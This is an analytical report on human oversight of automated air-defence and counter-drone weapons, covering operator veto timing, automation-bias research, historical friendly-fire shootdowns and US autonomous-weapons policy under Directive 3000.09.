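Suppose 20 drones arrive together, the veto window lasts 10 seconds and each check takes 4 seconds. One operator reviews two drones and is halfway through the third when the windows close. The system then engages the other 18 without a completed review. Under the operating manual, all 20 engagements had a human on the loop, but in practice the operator was out of the loop for 18 of them.

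Reviewing all 20 would take one operator 80 seconds, and a drone at 30 metres per second covers 2.4 kilometres in that time. Ten operators could do it within the 10 seconds if they could divide up the tracks efficiently. Making the checks faster is less promising, because one operator fitting 20 into 10 seconds would have only half a second for each, which is barely time to look and react.

The same operator can review every drone if one arrives every 4 seconds, but if one arrives every 2 seconds, the operator falls behind and about half go unreviewed in a long raid. An attacker therefore has reason to make drones arrive close together, even if the defence has plenty of interceptors.

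Whether an operator can check each target also depends on the weapon. The laser described earlier needs about 5 seconds per drone, so an operator who takes 4 seconds per check can stay ahead of it. The system should then open the veto windows one after another, in the laser's firing order. Human review adds almost no delay after the first target. But if a microwave weapon hits dozens of drones with one pulse, no one can review all those targets separately before it fires.

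### How well people check a machine's choice

The discussion so far has assumed an operator who is slow but makes no mistakes. Real operators do make mistakes, and one of the best documented is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than it deserves. It can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation, or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded.

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, for the first kind of mistake in May 2025. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. The taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail distinguished the two sides. After five practice rounds, the cadets classified ten aircraft under limits of 10 or 7 seconds, with parts of the picture obscured.

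In most rounds, the cadets then received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could see the correct answer:

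| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer when the advice was wrong, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to a correct AI answer, share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful for a supervisor, because it leaves out the trials in which the advice was right. It suggests that military training may help, though the design can't show that it was the cause. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, and people who can do a task themselves need advice less. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but that may not remove the whole difference.

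Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as a reluctance to accept good advice, and conclude that this was much more common than over-reliance. That conclusion looks doubtful, because the number of trials in that row roughly matches the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. People who were already right and kept their answer would then have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

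Encouragingly, cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, compared with 4.6 per cent when it was supposedly still in testing. They seem to have considered how reliable the advice was. An operator who knows, for example, that the classifier does badly against urban backgrounds might use similar judgement.

Deciding whether to veto an attack in the time allowed is probably harder than the task in this experiment. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a supervisor sees a track that the machine has already labelled hostile. The cadets also dealt with one aircraft at a time, and no weapon fired if they did not respond.

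The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A supervisor will therefore probably stop fewer wrong engagements if aborting takes three menu clicks than if it has its own button, even when there is time for either.

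High accuracy can also be a problem. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A supervisor who has watched many correct engagements may pay little attention to the next one.

The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper about pathologists who work with AI, cites one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied less. The effect may depend on the task. Hurried people might accept whatever the machine suggests, or ignore its suggestions because reading them takes time.

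*GURU* reports that one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds in field studies for OFFSET, a DARPA programme on robot swarms, but that the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. Judging whether 100 unknown objects are hostile is a different job from supervising one's own robots, and may well be harder.

For the raid of 20, lack of time matters much more than bias. Suppose the machine has labelled one friendly drone among the 20 tracks as hostile, and the operator picks two tracks to check at random. The operator has a 10 per cent chance of picking the friendly one. If the operator then wrongly agrees with the machine 8.3 per cent of the time, as the cadets did, the chance of saving the drone is about 9 per cent. At the civilians' rate, it is about 8 per cent. Better training would raise that chance by a percentage point, while a longer window or a better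 choice of tracks could raise it by tens of points.

### Giving the supervisor less to check

Grouping is the simplest way to save time. If the software sorts the 20 drones into four groups of five and each group takes 5 seconds to check, the operator can review ten drones in the window instead of two. But the operator then checks each drone less thoroughly. The friendly object most likely to be among the attackers is the defender's own interceptor, which is chasing them. Grouping drones by launch point or by a shared course since detection would help keep the interceptor out of the attackers' groups.

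The operator could also approve firing on the whole raid, which leaves the full 10 seconds for a single decision covering all 20 drones. It is much easier to judge whether 20 objects flying in together from the enemy's side are an attack than to identify each one. This approval is a late form of pre-authorisation, given when the raid is already on the screen instead of the evening before.

An approval that covers everything in the eastern sector for the next five minutes also covers a medical helicopter that enters in the fourth minute. Limiting the approval to the 20 tracks on the screen avoids this, but requires another decision when the second wave appears. That seems worthwhile, since the second decision takes seconds.

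A third method is to ask the operator only about doubtful tracks, which *JP 3-01* calls managing by exception. If the friendly drone in the raid of 20 is among the software's two most doubtful tracks 60 per cent of the time, checking those two raises the chance of saving it from 9 to about 55 per cent, without extra time or staff. Ranking tracks by urgency doesn't give this improvement, because the operator first checks the drones closest to impact, which may be the most obvious attackers.

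The method fails when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong identification, as it may with a friendly drone of the same model as the attackers'. The manual warns that automated systems can make mistakes and that operators must maintain their own understanding of the situation. Occasionally checking a track that the software has identified with high confidence would catch some of these errors. Units could also insert simulated friendly tracks into drills and count how often supervisors stop the system from firing on them, which would give a commander more information than the label "human on the loop".

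The most cautious remedy is to hold fire unless the operator approves the shot. With 19 attackers and one friendly drone, the operator checks two of the 20 tracks and on average approves shots at 1.9 attackers, while the other 17.1 fly on. A prison worried about smuggled phones might accept that, because a missed drone does limited harm and an operator seldom faces 20 at once, but a convoy under attack could not.

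The default can vary by track. Under a mixed rule, the operator gives one approval to engage the raid, which lets the system fire on the clear attackers. Each doubtful track needs separate approval, and the system holds fire if the operator doesn't get to it. This reserves the operator's limited time for the doubtful tracks, where it is most useful, and keeps the system from firing on them just because the operator is overloaded.

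Attackers would adapt to such a rule by making their drones look doubtful, for instance by copying the speed and route of a delivery drone. The commander would then also need to set in advance how close a doubtful track may come before the system stops waiting for an answer.

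## When automated defences hit the wrong target

Early on 23 March 2003, the crew of an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether a track on their screen was an attack. They fired, and the missile destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) is one of the few public inquiries that trace such a mistake from the sensor to the launch.

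### Patriot in 2003

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend from about 5,500 metres and was keeping to the published speeds and heights for the return. Patriot's software compared its track with stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and could have destroyed the battery's own radar. The criteria covered the many types of anti-radiation missile found worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The symbol on the screen showed a missile coming directly at the battery.

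The battery also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

The software classified the track as a missile partly because of the missing reply, which was also the main evidence the crew had for checking that classification. So although a person checked the classification before the launch, the check was not independent of the software.

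Better information was available elsewhere, but the crew could not see the wider air picture because their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal adds that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the unit had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before. The British board of inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

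The board also concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. According to The Cove, an Australian Army training site, three minutes passed between classification and destruction. A Patriot missile covers the 25 kilometres to the Tornado in well under a minute, so the crew may have had longer than the inquiry's one minute. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The US Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft.

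On 2 April two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18C back to the carrier Kitty Hawk, according to The Register (2004). This time the system had classified the jet as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, covers both shootdowns in its public summary but does not explain who or what authorised the second launch. In a third incident, Fox News reported, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot, who took the battery for an enemy one, bombed its radar.

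The board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq did not launch. In 30 days Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot also made two mistaken engagements, which caused deaths. That is about one mistake per 20,000 sorties, but two of Patriot's eleven engagements. This is the same base-rate problem as in the airport example.

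The board judged eight of the nine correct engagements to be successes and the ninth a probable success, and no ballistic missile that attacked a defended area caused damage or loss of life. It therefore did not propose switching off the automation, but recommended giving operators more control, connecting air defences to each other, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and repairing the IFF system, which had already performed badly in many exercises.

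### A Phalanx and a towed target

On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri's Phalanx gun shot down an American A-6E Intruder, an incident often included in lists of accidents with automatic weapons. The jet was towing a practice target about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii to test how fast the ship's crew responded. According to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the crew locked onto the plane instead of the target. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the Yuugiri picked them up.

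People first suspected that the gun had failed mechanically. *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (The Virginian-Pilot, 1996) reports that the Japanese inquiry instead blamed the gunnery officer, who ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and the captain, who failed to notice the mistake. The gun fired as ordered, and it had no means of identifying the larger of two approaching objects as the one it should not hit.

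The length of the tow cable determines how easily the officer could have avoided the accident, and the two governments disagreed about it. American officials put the target 2.5 miles (4 kilometres) behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official said 100 metres. The jet was flying at 340 knots, or 175 metres per second. If it passed straight over the ship with the target 4 kilometres behind, it would have left the gun's 1,500-metre range about 6 seconds before the target entered it, so the officer could have fired safely by waiting for the jet to leave. If the cable was 100 metres long, the target followed only 0.6 seconds behind, and both would have been in range together for nearly the whole pass. Waiting would not have helped, and the outcome would have depended on which object the radar had locked onto.

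### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 at the army's training centre at Lohatla. The official account is quite different from the one in the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008), which described a computerised gun that had malfunctioned, and from the accident's lasting reputation as a case of a robot firing on its crew.

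*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007), the defence minister's statement to parliament, describes eight guns in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. The crews had set the guns to manual mode, in which they aim the gun and clamp the barrel in position. In electric mode, a computer keeps the barrel within preset boundaries. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left and fired along the row.

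According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, a board of inquiry found a break in the part that links the hand-drive selector to the gearbox that turns the gun. No sensor had detected a target and no software had chosen one. Pins had sheared on 10 of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the army's board and the police both ruled out a software fault. Both also ruled out negligence, but Richard Young, who runs a defence technology company, disagreed. From the information he had, the gun seemed to be missing its end-stops, physical barriers that would have kept it from turning beyond a set arc and cut its power.

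Nobody could have intervened once the gun began to swing, because even the longest reported burst, two seconds, is too short for someone to understand what is happening and cut the power. Accounts of the burst differ. Lekota first spoke of 15 to 20 shots in under a second, the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) gives an eighth of a second, and Engelbrecht gives eight shells in two seconds. These figures can't all be right, since 15 shots in an eighth of a second would be 120 a second, well above the rate of a Phalanx.

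### When people made the decision

The American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew took it for an F-14 fighter. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while sailors in the control room reported that it was descending and gaining speed.

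The captain of the Vincennes decided to fire a little under four minutes after learning of the possible threat. Radio warnings had gone unanswered, and his crew was mostly sure the aircraft was a threat. The ship's system had the right data, but the crew misread them under stress. A rule that a person can fire only if the system also classifies the target as a threat might have saved flight 655. It would not have saved the Tornado, because in that case the software was wrong and the people accepted its conclusion.

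On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq hours earlier and was expecting a response. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the unit had moved and its crew had not realigned its equipment with north, leaving it off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner, which was climbing away from the airport, therefore seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the coordination centre, and he fired without the permission he needed. The airliner had taken off only about two minutes earlier, so he had at most that long to decide.

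Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, found no evidence that the attack was premeditated but criticised Iran's account as incomplete. The details in that account therefore deserve less confidence than those of the British inquiry. If they are right, a required approval step failed because the operator could skip it. A launcher that physically needed a code from the coordination centre would not have fired, but it would also have been unable to fire in a real attack if the link had failed.

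A person can also be wrong when several sources agree. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to an approaching enemy. Ramos authorised fire, and two American Rangers were wounded. Ramos argues for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions in ground combat but accepts that autonomous weapons may work in "structured airspace", where the sky is uncluttered and targets are easy to tell apart. The Tornado is a good counterexample because it was flying a published route through that kind of airspace. The route's planners had not allowed for the Patriot batteries, and the battery's crew lacked the information to recognise the aircraft.

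### Confirmed cases from 2024 to 2026

On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. It shot one down and narrowly missed the other, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025). The jets were returning from a mission against the Houthis in Yemen, and the ship's crew mistook them for incoming missiles. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the ship fired two missiles.

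The Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* cites an account that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day and that the radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. The crew lost their independent checks much as the Patriot crew had, but the Navy blamed misidentification by people under pressure rather than one faulty device.

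White's F/A-18C, the Tornado and the jets the Gettysburg fired at were all on their way home. A returning aircraft flies towards the place the weapon protects, often while descending, so its path resembles an attacker's. The same is true of a scout drone returning to its tank.

The war with Iran has produced two more losses of this kind. Three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait in early March 2026 during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members were safe (CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026)). The Wall Street Journal, quoted in The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), traced the shots to a Kuwaiti fighter, citing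 three people familiar with the first reports. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that the fighter may have launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. If so, a pilot made the decision to fire, but officials have not confirmed this account.

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, after several Iranian drone and missile attacks. Two days later Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The investigation continues, and nothing published so far suggests that automation was involved. *CENTCOM confirms F-16 pilot's forced ejection near Strait of Hormuz* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has decided to use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly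 fire". Anyone searching for later cases will therefore need both terms.

The closest cases to everyday counter-drone work happened in Texas. In February 2026 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a laser near El Paso at what its staff took for a Mexican drug cartel's drone. An American official told NPR that the object appeared to have been a party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026), but Fortune (2026) reports that the laser hit nothing. The transportation secretary had announced that "the threat has been neutralized", so the shot might have been counted as a successful interception.

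About two weeks later, on 26 February, the US military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone about 80 kilometres southeast of El Paso. Members of Congress said it belonged to CBP. Neither incident hurt anyone, but each led the aviation authorities to close airspace, and the first closure stopped flights at El Paso's airport. The published accounts don't describe how the military identified the drone or whether software recommended the shot. A list of flights shared between the military and CBP could have shown whose drone it was. A better classifier would not have been enough, because it would only have confirmed that the object was a drone.

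### What caused the mistakes, and what approval could have changed

| Case | Main causes | Time to decide | Would a human approval step have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | People misread correct data | Under 4 minutes | No, the captain approved the shot |
| A-6E Intruder, 1996 | Order given too early | Probably seconds | No, an officer gave the order and the captain missed the error |
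| Tornado, 2003 | Broad criteria, failed IFF, misplaced trust | About 1 minute | No, unless the approver had other information |
| F/A-18C, 2003 | Wrong classification | Not public | Unknown |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Mechanical fault | 2 seconds at most | No |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Misaligned equipment, lost message | At most 2 minutes | Possibly, if the operator could not have skipped it |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | People misidentified jets, failed equipment | Not clear | No, the crew chose to fire |
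| CBP drone, 2026 | Owner not recognised | Not public | Only if someone had asked CBP |

Approval by a person would clearly have prevented none of these eight incidents, mostly because a person had already decided to fire. Approval can still be useful, since the table leaves out any accidents it prevented and the many nights on which a crew looked at a false alarm and did not fire. The table is better evidence about what kind of approval works. In the Tornado and CBP cases, and perhaps that of flight 752, someone away from the weapon had the useful knowledge, so a second person at the same screen would probably have agreed with the first.

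Calling battalion headquarters to reach such a person might fit into the minute available in the Tornado case, but it would use up a ten-second veto window against a small drone. Short-range defences therefore need the information before the attack, in the form of flight lists, return corridors and tested IFF codes. After the Tornado inquiry, the Commander-in-Chief of RAF Strike Command recommended something similar, that every aircraft should exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off and that the cockpit should show a warning whenever the IFF fails.

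Time pressure explains less about these mistakes than it seems to. The Vincennes crew had minutes, during which they grew more certain of their mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, which would have been enough if they had waited. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting could have let it destroy the radar and kill them. Their training prepared them much better for that threat than for a sky full of friendly aircraft.

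The two airliner shootdowns, which both followed human decisions, killed 466 people, while the two Patriot shootdowns killed three. This doesn't show that people are more dangerous than machines, because the totals depend mostly on how many people were on board. The Tornado shootdown also involved both, since software made the first error and a crew launched the missile.

### Why these cases don't give an error rate

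Eight cases over 38 years are too few to compare machine-led and human-led errors, and they are not a random sample. They are known because people died, an aircraft was lost or an airport closed. A soldier who finds a friendly quadcopter caught in a defensive net may untangle it and not report it. Ukraine gave a total for Russian drones destroyed by interceptors in March 2026, but no count of Ukrainian drones hit by mistake.

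Patriot in 2003 is a rare case where the number of friendly flights is known, but two mistakes in 41,000 sorties are still compatible with a true rate anywhere between about one in 170,000 and one in 5,700. The real uncertainty is larger, because that calculation treats each flight as a separate trial even though they shared the same software, the same unreliable IFF and the same training. The same equipment could also produce a very different share of wrong engagements in a war with more enemy missiles and fewer friendly aircraft.

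Near misses would be useful to study because they are probably much more common than mistaken attacks, but the public mostly learns of them by accident. The Register quotes someone who was present when a representative of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst through the door shouting "Don't shoot!" The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire, according to a Business Insider report carried by Ubiratã Online. Knowing why the crew held fire might be as useful as knowing why they fired at the other two.

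## National rules on who may approve an automatic engagement

US policy requires senior officials to approve some automatic weapons before the armed forces develop them and again before units receive them, but it does not require a person to approve each shot an automatic defence fires. According to the Congressional Research Service, Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the policy as Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

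The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, so it applies to automatic nets as well as automatic guns. But it binds only the Defense Department. Customs and Border Protection, which fired the laser at a supposed cartel drone near El Paso, doesn't have to follow it, and neither does a police force that buys an interceptor.

### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets ...". A weapon with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who watches it and can override it, still counts as autonomous. The directive calls such a weapon "operator-supervised" if its design lets the operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

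That definition sets no minimum time for a veto and no maximum number of targets per operator. In the raid of 20 drones, a design with an abort button would probably count as operator-supervised, even though the operator had time to check only two of them.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Software may find and track the targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the interceptor. Anvil, as American forces use it, is semi-autonomous because an operator orders each interception.

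A specific target group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. If an operator selects all 20 tracks of a raid on the screen and approves them together with a single click, the engagement is therefore semi-autonomous. If the commander instead approves "any drone under 25 kilograms within 2 kilometres of the runway until five in the morning", the weapon selects the targets and is autonomous. The same drones might be destroyed under either approval, but under the first someone has at least seen the objects on a screen.

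A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the approvals required for an autonomous weapon, unless an exemption applies. An American version of Ukraine's Sky Sentinel turret, which can reportedly fire by itself, would still count as autonomous even if its users agreed to fire it only by pressing a button.

In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, describes the wording on dual-mode weapons as a new clarification. The definitions still cause disputes, and in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), Tan argues for updating them.

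### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Scharre calls this phrase a centrepiece of the American position in United Nations talks and notes that the 2023 revision left it unchanged. The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

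The phrase can't mean that a person must approve every target, because the same directive permits weapons that select targets by themselves. Yet a Pentagon official told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The text doesn't require that, but the official may have been describing how the Pentagon operates, or using "in the loop" loosely to mean that someone is responsible.

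The more specific requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. Scharre notes that the limit on area is new, and concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without bounds in time and place. The controls must also make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take, so an operator should be able to tell from the screen that the system will fire if they do nothing.

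The armed forces must test each weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy, and train its operators. The 2012 version required these measures to "ensure" that the weapon worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires only that they provide "sufficient confidence", which Scharre describes as softer. The newer wording is also more accurate, since no test programme can cover everything that might fly past a base.

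The directive accepts some risk of hitting the wrong target. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives, not as "never engaging targets". A base commander could reasonably accept fewer unintended engagements beside a civilian airport than at the front, but the directive gives no figure for either.

British and NATO wording is similarly open and sets no minimum time for an operator to act. The Cove quotes a British defence publication of November 2024 that requires "appropriate human oversight". It also quotes NATO principles that call for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility.

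### The senior review, and how a defence can skip it

Three officials conduct the senior review before formal development: the under secretaries of defence for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

The reviewers check whether the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to anything that is not a target. Before the weapon is fielded, they also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone will monitor for changes in its surroundings that could cause failures. Both checks address weaknesses that contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

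Patriot, however, would probably not need this review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covers the defence of staffed installations and of crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft. It excludes weapons that select people as targets, but Scharre lists aircraft among the permitted targets and does not limit this to uncrewed aircraft.

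A time-critical attack is a good reason to let a weapon fire automatically, but a weaker reason to skip the review, which takes place long before any attack. Experience is a more plausible justification. Navies had used Phalanx for more than 30 years when the directive first appeared, and reviewing every familiar naval gun would have taken up senior officials' time and taught them little. That justification is weaker for a new interceptor whose classifier has to distinguish small drones from birds.

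Weapons exempt from the senior review still need testing, legal review and approval through the ordinary purchasing process. The 2023 version also requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt, which Scharre describes as creating a box to tick.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) excluded the legal review from such waivers. The 2023 waiver clause omits this exception, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews.

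The public knows little about how often the review takes place. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). For at least the directive's first six years, then, its definitions and exemptions kept every weapon out of the review. In June 2026 the department still disclosed little about how it applied the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

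### What changed for uncrewed platforms in 2023

Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 revision lengthened the document from 15 to 24 pages without adding major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The revision allows more than before in two respects.

The 2012 exemption covered only "manned installations" and the onboard defence of "manned platforms". Scharre explains that this kept people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 version permits networked defence, in which a weapon elsewhere receives its targets over a data link. The people at the base may then be unable to reach the weapon if it malfunctions.

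A separate exemption now covers operator-supervised weapons that defend "operationally deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and/or vessels" against equipment. Scharre points out that it omits the words "local defense" and the requirement that the attack be time-critical or a saturation attack. A weapon that protects an uncrewed vehicle can therefore qualify for an exemption more easily than one that protects soldiers, and the text gives no reason for the difference.

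The revision also dropped a rule about lost links. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform had to be designed so that it could not choose new targets if communications failed. The 2023 text has only the general requirement that a weapon stop or request operator input when it can't complete an engagement as intended. The old rule gave designers much clearer guidance on what an interceptor should do under jamming.

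### Three weapons put through the directive

Suppose a staffed base keeps a net interceptor in a box by the runway. If a guard orders each capture, the interceptor is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If it launches by itself while the guard watches, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the exemption for installations covers its use against an attacking drone or a raid of many drones.

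The directive's exemption from senior review is harder to apply to a camera drone hovering over the fence. The guidance for American bases issued in January 2026 treats unauthorised surveillance of a designated facility as a threat, but the exemption refers to attacks, and a hovering drone usually leaves time for a person to decide. An interceptor intended to capture such drones automatically might therefore need the review.

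The directive also exempts from senior review autonomous weapons that apply only "non-lethal, non-kinetic force" to equipment, and this exemption requires neither an operator nor a time-critical attack. Whether it covers nets depends on whether they count as kinetic, which is disputed. If a net is non-kinetic, as Cowan described DroneHunter's, it might launch with nobody watching and still need no senior review. If a net is a physical weapon, as in the Army manual, the exemption doesn't apply. The second reading seems safer, because a netted drone can fall on someone. The 2012 version's example of non-kinetic force was electronic attack, which is very different from physically pulling down an aircraft.

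Another example is a machine-gun turret on an uncrewed supply vehicle. The turret fires at approaching drones by itself, and an operator several kilometres away can stop it. In 2012 it would have needed the senior review because nobody was on board the vehicle. Since 2023 it has been exempt as long as it defends uncrewed vehicles and fires only at equipment. It needs the review if the army wants it to fire automatically at soldiers too.

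The exemption also depends on supervision. If jamming cuts the link and the turret keeps choosing targets, its operator can no longer stop it. The definition is based on what the designers built the weapon to allow, so the turret might still formally count as "operator-supervised" throughout the outage. A turret that stops firing when the link fails, as Trophy reportedly does on uncrewed vehicles, avoids this problem but leaves the vehicle undefended.

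The third weapon is an interceptor that patrols 40 kilometres in front of the nearest base and attacks any Shahed-type drone it finds. It is autonomous because its target is a class of drone. It also defends no particular installation or vehicle, and 40 kilometres is hard to call local, so it would almost certainly need the senior review.

The answer is less certain if the same interceptor belongs to a base's defensive network and attacks only drones heading towards the base. In a networked defence, the weapon may be away from the base, and the directive sets no maximum distance. But "local defense" must exclude some uses, or the drafters would not have needed the term.

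| Weapon, firing by itself under supervision | Senior review under the 2012 version? | Senior review under the 2023 version? |
|---|---|---|
| Net interceptor stationed at a staffed base, against an attack that leaves little time | No | No |
| Gun turret defending the uncrewed vehicle that carries it, against drones | Yes | No |
| Interceptor hunting a type of drone far from any protected site | Yes | Almost certainly |

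Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region, must get specific approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. For example, a commander would need that approval before using the base's interceptor to patrol the border.

Under the directive, officials approve individual weapon systems, which suits a gun with its own radar better than a network. In *Defining Autonomy*, the Washington think tank CSIS argues for treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. As in the DroneHunter example, new command software alone can make an interceptor attack autonomously, so officials who reviewed only the interceptor could miss the software that now controls the decision to attack.

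### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive had no fixed revision cycle before this.

No new text had appeared publicly by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it, but outsiders can examine only the 2023 version.

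The memorandum gives some idea of what the revision might look like. It calls for rapid adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for reliable, controllable systems that respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Stopping the next shot after a mistaken one might satisfy that definition, so the definition alone does not guarantee a veto before each engagement.

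The order came during a wider dispute over AI in weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026 for rejecting contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

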